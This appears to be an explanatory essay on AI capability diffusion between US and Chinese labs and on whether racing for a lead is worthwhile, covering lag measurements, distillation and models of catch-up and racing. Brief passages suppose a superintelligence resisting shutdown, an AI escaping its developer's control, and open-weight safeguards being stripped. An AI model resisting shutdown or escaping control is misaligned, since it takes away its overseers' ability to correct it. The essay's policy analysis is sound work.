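# Does the fast spread of AI capabilities favour cooperation and defence over racing for a lead?

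## The argument and its alternatives

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. The best known are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot behind them. A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capabilities. Many executives and officials want to lengthen the American lead because they expect whoever first builds AI well beyond human ability to gain a lasting economic and military advantage. Critics answer that rivals reproduce each advance within months. If nobody can keep a lead, they argue, racing (developing as fast as possible to be first or stay ahead) achieves little and adds a lot of danger. They think governments would do better to work on international agreements, controls over a few dangerous abilities, or making society harder to harm.

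It matters whose lead is at stake. OpenAI can lose its lead to Anthropic without the United States losing anything to China. Most of the policy dispute is about the US lead over China.

### What a lead is and how it leaks

People measure leads in months, and there are two ways to count. The raw lead is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today. If an American lab reached some level of ability in January and a Chinese lab got there in September, the raw lead would be eight months. But if the American lab froze its work in September, the Chinese lab might close the gap in three months by copying, or need two years because it lacks chips. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security policy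 at Anthropic, put the United States six to nine months ahead of China. That looks like a raw lead, but judging whether the leader can safely pause requires the catch-up time.

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, happens by five main routes:

- Distillation: a follower puts a great many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers, so that it picks up some of the same abilities.
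- Published research: a lab describes a method in a paper, and any competent team can try it.
- Open weights: a developer posts its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and from then on anyone can download, run and modify the model and nobody can recall it.
- Theft: spies or insiders copy the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep private.
- Independent work: the follower's own engineers get to the same result, sometimes by a different path and on older chips.

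American companies complain loudly about distillation. Chhabra said that virtually all of China's leading labs do it, and that the United States could have been a year to 18 months ahead without it. The estimate of the lead is a guess about what would have happened, and it comes from a company that sells the models in question. Xiao, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had given a Chinese view of the dispute in April 2026 in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao describes distillation as a widely used technique for getting small models to approximate large ones, with an ambiguous legal status, and points out that American firms have used similar methods among themselves.

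People can obtain an open-weight model without trickery. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and then posted the weights for anyone to download. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it the best open-weight model.

### The argument in steps

1. Capabilities spread fast, so that rivals match a new ability within months. (Empirical.)
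2. Therefore no developer or country can keep a lead. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
3. Racing for a lead is costly and dangerous. (Empirical in principle, though it mostly concerns events that have not happened yet.)
4. Therefore effort should go to agreements between rivals, to capability nonproliferation (keeping particular dangerous abilities from spreading), or to societal resilience (society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm). (Strategic.)

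Step 4 also depends on two strategic premises. The first is that a lead that will not last is not worth having, and the second is that the alternatives to racing still work when capabilities spread fast. A reader who doubts either premise can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

Step 2 is also ambiguous. "Cannot keep a lead" might mean that the gap closes, or that each advance spreads to the follower after seven months while the leader moves on to the next one. In the second case, the follower stays seven months behind and the leader keeps its lead.

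### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing, and diffusion is only part of their argument. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They reject the view that a country serves its own interest by reaching AGI first. They say this view rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it brings a decisive advantage (one that lets its holder determine the long-run outcome before rivals can respond), that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be.

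They then model the choice as a game between two countries and adjust the payoffs as they go. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers | After doubting the decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

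The first column of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

The dangers bring the payoff for a mutual race down to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways to reach catastrophe: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Alignment research aims to get AI to do what its designers intend, and achieving that removes only the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time and some openness, and a race leaves little room for them. Racing also hurts the technical work. A test that finds a system dangerous is of little use to a lab that cannot stop without falling behind, and if development runs twice as fast, researchers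 have half as long to work with each generation of models.

Diffusion affects the last column. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that dominating everyone else may take more than being one step ahead, something like level 30 against a rival's level 15. Theft, distillation and diminishing returns to computing power all make a gap that size hard to open. A country that saw itself about to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. They therefore cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

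That is right only in the strict sense, because on their final numbers racing is still never the worse choice. It scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back, and 1 against 0 if the rival races. But mutual restraint can now hold, since neither country gains by abandoning it. Whether to race then depends on what the rival will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They deny that any opponent is certain to, and argue that racing is itself likely to provoke a rival into racing. They prefer cooperation, with verification to detect cheating and penalties to make it unprofitable. They are more doubtful about deterrence by threats against AI projects, because a strike on a data centre could escalate to nuclear war.

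The two returned to the subject in October 2026 with a third author, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They warn that a country that races may be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of AI. They mention the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, but observe that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Diffusion may therefore not reduce tensions by itself, because it can shrink the advantage to be gained from racing without reducing that fear.

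### The reply

One reply is that a short lead can decide the outcome. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, so that the United States and its allies can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Its example is Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese lab had built that model first, Beijing would have had first use of it.

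The other reply is that a leader can use a short lead to work on safety. A developer some months ahead can test for longer, or slow down, without falling behind. Anthropic also makes this argument, writing that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its chief executive has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

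People who defend leads often use both replies together, but a country can't use the same months of its lead both to slow down and to press its advantage. One careful leader is also not enough, because its pause covers only its own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes of a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, where the risk depends on how each of them trains and tests its systems.

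*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of not questioning its beliefs and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

The sharper disagreement is over how defending a lead affects cooperation. Anthropic holds that talks with China on AI safety go best when the United States is far ahead. Xiao holds nearly the reverse, arguing that Washington now treats slowing its competitors as a goal in itself, which splits the world into technological blocs and makes cooperation harder just as talks on military AI become more urgent. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. He says in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor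 Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) that this simple statement took nearly a year to negotiate. The Biden administration had restricted chip sales to China, so the controls did not rule out agreement. We can't tell from one agreement whether the two sides would have agreed on more without the controls.

### Strategy when nobody knows how easy copying is

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) also offer a way to sort the dispute. They argue that most confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and improves itself) or stall for a long time at a useful but limited level, whether catching up is easy or hard, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds,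 with different advice for Washington in each.

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, China racing | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project; a pact to slow down is possible but fragile | Race defensively and build resilience |
| Superintelligence, China not racing | The US can more comfortably slow down on its own | A brief window for the US; holding back is more attractive, though risky |
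| Limited AI, China racing | A long contest in research and adoption | Innovate at least as fast as China and spread American systems abroad |
| Limited AI, China not racing | A comfortable lead, with room to work on safety | Investment follows expected revenue |

The right-hand column is surprising given the four-step argument, because easy copying does not lead Sullivan and Feldman to give up the race. In both worlds where copying is easy and China is racing, they want the United States to keep pace, partly because even a short period behind a rival would leave it exposed. They are most comfortable with slowing down alone where catching up is hard, since no rival is close enough to take advantage. In their scheme, whether China races matters at least as much as the speed of diffusion. Sullivan's claim to PBS was accordingly modest: if rivals go on copying each advance quickly, "we're in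 much less of a winner-take-all world".

The advice in each box is the authors' judgement about American interests, and they concede that the real answers lie somewhere between the extremes. They also note that the answers depend partly on US policy, since tighter export controls make catching up harder. This means that step 1 of the argument is partly a matter of policy, although it looks the most like a plain fact.

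### Which problem each alternative solves

Step 4 offers agreements, nonproliferation and resilience as if any of them would do. They deal with different threats.

A country can negotiate an agreement with a rival state, which has interests to bargain over and data centres that inspectors might visit. If both sides slow down, the agreement also lowers the chance that one of them loses control of a system it built in a hurry. It does nothing about a criminal group running downloaded weights. Fast diffusion reduces what a country gains by racing, and Sullivan and Feldman think that shared alarm over a technology anyone can copy could make a deal between Washington and Beijing more viable, though still hard to enforce. But diffusion also increases the number of countries and companies that a deal has to cover.

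Nonproliferation is meant to stop small malicious groups, such as one seeking a model's help in making a biological weapon. It offers little protection against China, which can develop the same ability itself. Fast diffusion hurts this approach most directly. As Anthropic points out, anyone who has a model's open weights can remove the safeguards, and any state or non-state actor can then use the model for attacks that its makers tried to block.

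Resilience helps regardless of who holds the capability. Patched software is harder for both spy agencies and gangs to attack, and it may slow down an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Sullivan and Feldman turn to resilience in cyber defence, biosecurity and infrastructure for the scenario in which superintelligence is within reach, copying is easy and China is racing. But the fast spread of capabilities that makes these defences necessary also leaves less time to build them, and patching does not stop a rival state from gaining a large lead in AI.

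These measures work least well against an AI system beyond anyone's control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people could switch off a superintelligence determined to prevent it, so developers would have to stop before building one. Every developer at the frontier would have to be willing to do so, and diffusion increases their number.

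## How fast rivals catch up

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to twelve months behind the best American ones. Two systematic measurements put the gap at seven and eight months. Both figures are unadjusted and compare only models the public can use.

### Lags measured in months

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Because the average covers several years, it is a poor guide to changes since the summer.

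*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Since January 2026, open models had trailed by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. This comparison overlaps with the national one because some of the strongest open models are Chinese. The lag is also roughly how long it takes for a frontier capability to become available for anyone to download.

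The open models trailed by eight points, which Edwards and Emberson compare to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out at least six months apart. An eight-point gap therefore corresponded to a four-month lag in one comparison and at least six months of progress in another, so scores can't be converted into time at a fixed rate.

The US government's figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, with AI models in place of pupils. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ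 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI then plotted the models' abilities against time and fitted a trend line to each country's best models. The eight months is the American line's lead.

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high.

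DeepSeek's own results were much more favourable, placing V4 Pro roughly level with two American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains a good part of the difference.

| Test | Status of the questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
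| PortBench (software) | Non-public | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Non-public | 79% | 46% |

V4 Pro trails by three to seven points on the public tests in this table and by 33 or 34 on the others. One reason for the difference is that a test can't show a large gap when every model scores above 90% on it. Another may be that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

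### Why the numbers disagree

Other widely reported figures are percentages, and they make the American lead look nearly gone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, down from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

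A small gap in benchmark scores can accompany a lag of many months. V4 Pro scores about 6% below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, yet CAISI places it eight months behind. The Stanford report itself warns that people increasingly question how reliable benchmarks are. The percentage gaps show a trend in China's favour, but they don't measure how many months of lead remain.

The measures can differ widely for a single model, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. On its release in July 2026, it passed Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the text ranking run by Arena, a site where people vote on answers from different models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the ranking as a sign that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. That same week Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded Arena, guessed that open models were perhaps two or three months behind, while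 an unnamed Anthropic executive still claimed a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese competitors. Both estimates appear in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) (roughly, "China's AI is only two or three months behind", and Silicon Valley can't sit still), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha that relays Bloomberg.

A week later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published their cyber tests of K3. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tests whether the model can build a complete working attack from a given software vulnerability. This is a very different skill from writing answers that website visitors prefer. A country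 can be well behind in hacking even if it is close behind in conversation, and the hacking gap matters more in a dispute about national security.

Long tasks magnify small differences too. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds only 22% of the time. The two models would look almost equal on a test of single steps, but an employer would find the second close to useless. Real work is usually more forgiving, since a good model catches some of its own errors, but short tests still tend to understate such gaps.

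Even the lag in months depends on how it is counted. Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Say a Chinese model scores 100 in September, and the leader scored 95 in January and 110 in April. The lag is eight months if measured from the January model, which is too long, and five if measured from the April model, which is too short. Scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to the scores and compare those, which is close to what CAISI does.

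All of these measurements also miss the models that companies keep to themselves. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and uses it in-house until releasing it in June, and a Chinese lab releases an equal model in December. The public lag is six months, but the American lab had the ability eleven months earlier. If the Chinese lab had also held its model back for five months, the two delays would cancel out. The hidden part of the lead is the difference between how long each side waits, and outsiders can rarely observe either wait. Keeping a model in-house also slows rivals down, because they can't query it to distil it.

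### How much of the catching up is copying

The most concrete figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which says it was a target. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures show a large effort to extract training data, but not how much it improved the three labs' models, so we can't tell from them how much of the catching up distillation explains.

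Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to examine how Chinese teams use American AI models to train their own. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported the results in November. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to teams short of chips because the American model solves a hard problem once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer as often as it likes.

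The review shows that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The review is weaker evidence that distillation keeps Chinese labs near the frontier, because many of the projects aimed to build small, cheap models for particular jobs, and one paper from February 2026 still used GPT-4o as the teacher, long after OpenAI had better models. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

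There is also decent evidence that Chinese labs' progress comes partly from their own work. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks, and such efficiency is hard to get by copying another model's answers. Bloomberg Intelligence likewise describes Chinese firms as taking a leaner approach than American labs, which have plenty of Nvidia chips. In June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese lab Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model does programming work by itself. A model that outperforms the models it learned from probably gained some of its ability another way. Z.AI followed in November with GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, or weights, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. By Stanford's count, China also accounts for 69.7% of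 AI patents worldwide and 23.2% of publications, though those totals measure activity more than quality.

The best test of whether copying matters is to make it harder and see who slows down, and this has started to happen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from late November, reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of a much larger model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were increasingly effective. This is one anonymous account of one delay, but it suggests that copying had made a real difference to Z.AI's progress. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 the same month.

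### A model of catching up

None of these measurements gives the catch-up time, because no leading developer has stopped for long enough for anyone to time its followers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tries to get at it with a model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion adds a share, d, of whatever gap G remains:

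follower's monthly progress = a + d × G

If the leader halts, the follower closes the gap quickly at first and then more slowly, because less and less remains to copy. Near the end it has only its own research. Write G₀ for the gap on the day the leader halts and u for the ratio of diffusion to own research on that day, so that u = d × G₀ / a. The gap then reaches zero after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d months.

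To compare this with the raw lead, suppose the follower had been keeping pace before the halt. It was then advancing by a + d × G₀ each month, so the raw lead was G₀ / (a + d × G₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in u alone:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

This is Gan's Proposition 1. The ratio equals 1 when the follower copies nothing, and it grows without limit as the follower copies more. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its raw lead if the follower copies anything from it.

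If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress (3.9 parts out of 4.9), and its own work supplies the rest. The follower copies about 13% of the remaining gap each month. It closes a little over two thirds of the gap in the first six months after the halt and the rest in the next six.

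The borrowed share depends heavily on the numbers one starts from:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | u | Share of the follower's progress that is borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% |

The raw lead of four to eight months and the catch-up time of roughly 12 months are scenario assumptions, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the resulting 80% share as implied by the model, not measured. The raw lead is at least in line with what Epoch AI and CAISI found, but the catch-up time is a judgement. The 80% therefore isn't evidence that Chinese labs copy most of what they know, since it is what would have to be true if the 12 months were right. It also covers every route of diffusion, not just distillation.

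A more elaborate version of the model, in which computing power grows and AI speeds up AI research, gives nearly the same share, 81%. Both versions assume the follower can copy from the leader's true frontier. If the best American models stay in-house, part of the lead is harder to copy, so a single rate d for the whole gap is too simple.

In the model, how long a leader could pause before rivals caught up depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation. If the American official is right that copying explains most of the narrowing of the gap, Chinese progress would slow sharply once the leader stopped, and the leader could pause for much longer than its raw lead. If Chinese labs mostly do their own work, a leader six months ahead could pause for about six months. Companies that complain of being copied are therefore unintentionally arguing that they could stop for a while without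 being overtaken.

### What lengthens the lag

A government can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by slowing copying. Gan's Proposition 5 compares the two. A small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the raw lead, while the same cut in the diffusion rate lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. If the catch-up time is 12 months and the raw lead is six, the effects are equal, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

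With a raw lead of eight months and the same 12-month catch-up time, cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds 0.8 months, while cutting diffusion by 10% adds 0.4. With a raw lead of four months, the two figures swap. Chip controls work better against a follower that does its own research, and security works better against one that copies.

Larger cuts don't add much time either. In the fuller version of the model, cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the diffusion rate raises it to 14.9. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either cut. Halving diffusion would mean closing off research papers and staff moves as well as fake accounts.

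The newest American measure mainly affects Chinese companies' own research. These companies had got around the ban on importing advanced Nvidia chips by renting them in data centres in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets that arrangement. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to ensure that nobody can get around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026).

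Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in US chip controls. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting an order. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because buyers there might pass them on.

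The same rule formally repealed most of a Biden-era regulation, including its export classification for AI model weights. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce that regulation. The US government has thus tightened controls on chips while formally dropping one on the spread of model weights. AI companies have had to do most of the work to counter distillation.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times reports that people familiar with the matter told Reuters the company expects this gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but one of the sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

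A lab could release models less often without falling further behind if each release were a bigger step. As a rough guide, if Moonshot's own research slowed to half its speed while copying went on as before, Gan's simple formula with a six-month lead would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. But Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cutoff, whereas the rule requires licences, which the government can grant. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get one, so much of the effect on Chinese training runs would come after mid-February 2027.

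## Whether a lead that leaks is still worth racing for

If rivals copy part of every advance, a lab that races keeps less of the reward. Economists studied this effect, which they call research spillovers, long before AI, and their models support only part of the case against racing. Each firm does less research when more of it leaks to competitors, but the technology doesn't necessarily advance more slowly, because every firm can also use what the others find.

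### Research that leaks to a competitor

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) sets out the classic model. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making each unit. The spillover rate, β, is the share of a firm's research that leaks to its rival for free, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). If firm 1 does x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost falls by x₁ + βx₂.

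Firm 2's research both helps and hurts firm 1. The part that leaks lowers firm 1's costs, but firm 2's own costs also fall, so it produces more, the price drops and firm 1 sells less. In this model a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's, so the net effect on firm 1's output is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the share of research that leaks. The effect is positive when more than half of the research leaks.

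A firm that decides alone ignores what its research does to its rival. When β is above one half it is ignoring a benefit, so it does less research than the two firms would choose together. When β is below one half it is ignoring a harm, and it does more. The amounts are:

research per firm, deciding alone = M(2 − β) / [4.5g − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

research per firm, deciding jointly = M(1 + β) / [4.5g − (1 + β)²]

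Here M is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the starting unit cost. The number g is larger when prices fall quickly as output grows, or when research gets expensive quickly. With M = 100 and g = 2, picked purely for illustration, the formulas give:

| Spillover rate β | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, jointly | Total fall in each firm's unit cost, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
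| 0 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 28.6 |
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 16.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 0.75 | 18.3 | 29.5 | 32.1 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 40.0 | 28.6 |

Firms acting alone do half as much research when everything leaks as when nothing does, which is the effect critics of racing have in mind. The last column gives them less support, because costs fall by just as much at full leakage as at none. Each firm does half the work and receives the other half from its rival. This holds for any values of M and g.

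Cooperation could also work against anyone who wants AI to slow down. In this model, cooperating firms decide jointly on research but still compete for customers. When everything leaks, this nearly triples research, from 14.3 to 40. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin count the increase as a gain because research in their model only makes products cheaper and never endangers anyone. Joint decisions reduce research only when little leaks, because then each firm's research mostly takes sales from the other. Labs that pooled their research in a world of fast diffusion might therefore speed up, unless their agreement also limited speed.

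Nobody has measured the spillover rate, β, for AI, and it can't be calculated from a seven-month lag. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, suggest that basic research leaks more than applied development. By that reasoning, a new idea about training should spread more easily than the engineering that makes it work on 100,000 chips.

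The model also leaves out time, so nobody in it can stay ahead for a while. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models two firms that compete indefinitely. A firm that falls behind must catch up, partly through its own research and partly through imitation, before it can take the lead. Firms tend to try hardest when they are level. Easier imitation shortens a lead, which discourages level firms, but it also keeps firms level more of the time. The paper finds that a little imitation almost always speeds up progress at the frontier, while a lot slows it towards zero.

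In their simplest case, no lead exceeds one step. Suppose a leader earns 1, level firms earn a third each and a follower earns nothing, with a discount rate of 0.05 and a research-cost coefficient of 1. If about 80% of catching up comes from imitation, level firms put in less than half the research effort they would without it, yet the frontier moves 14% faster. The frontier moves more slowly than it would with no imitation only when imitation supplies more than about 90% of catching up. Other inputs would change these percentages. A leader in this case stops researching until its rival draws level, which American labs plainly don't do, but Aghion and colleagues also find that the frontier speeds up and then slows down as imitation increases when leads can grow by many small steps.

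### A race in which everyone shares the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a catastrophe, which both of these models leave out. It is a companion to Gan's work on catch-up time, but its competitors are three firms in one country, and none starts with a lead.

The three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. One lab will win a commercial prize, and a lab improves its odds by reaching the end of the takeoff earlier. If any lab loses control of its AI, the resulting catastrophe destroys the value of all three labs.

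Gan measures danger by the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so twelve months at 1% each make a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means roughly an 11% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline, when labs are moving at racing speed, a month's delay by all of them removes 10.8% of cumulative hazard through better safety knowledge and adds back 2.6% through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction of 8.3% the value of a month (the figures differ slightly because of rounding).

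How large does that saving have to be before a racing lab accepts the delay? Gan's Proposition 1 gives the threshold:

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. It is what a lab loses by getting its money a month later.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, here 0.075 per month. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by about 2.5.
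- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs together stand to gain, here one half.

A single lab that delays by a month loses 0.25% to discounting and another 2.5%, given by κ(N − 1)π/N, because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Its total loss is 2.75%. But the lab runs only one of three frontiers, so its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would. For delaying alone to be worthwhile, the value of a month must therefore be at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

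That hurdle has three parts: 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest. The hazard externality is the danger that a lab's speed creates for other labs, which the lab leaves out of its own calculation. A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab slows them all together, so no lab's odds in the contest change and the calculation includes the full reduction in hazard. The hurdle then drops from 8.25% to 0.25%.

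| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed no longer affects the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, so it ignores any harm to the rest of humanity, yet it still almost stops capability research. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

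Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If Gan removes the contest first, risk falls by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any private gain, including better odds of the prize.

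The spread of capabilities through leaks could make a head start less valuable, and the head start accounts for most of the hurdle in Gan's baseline. Leaks do not affect discounting.

### If every finding spread at once

Proposition 3 covers the extreme case of diffusion, in which every lab publishes each capability finding immediately and all labs work from one shared frontier. A lab that does more research then advances its rivals as much as itself, so no lab can get ahead and there is no longer a contest.

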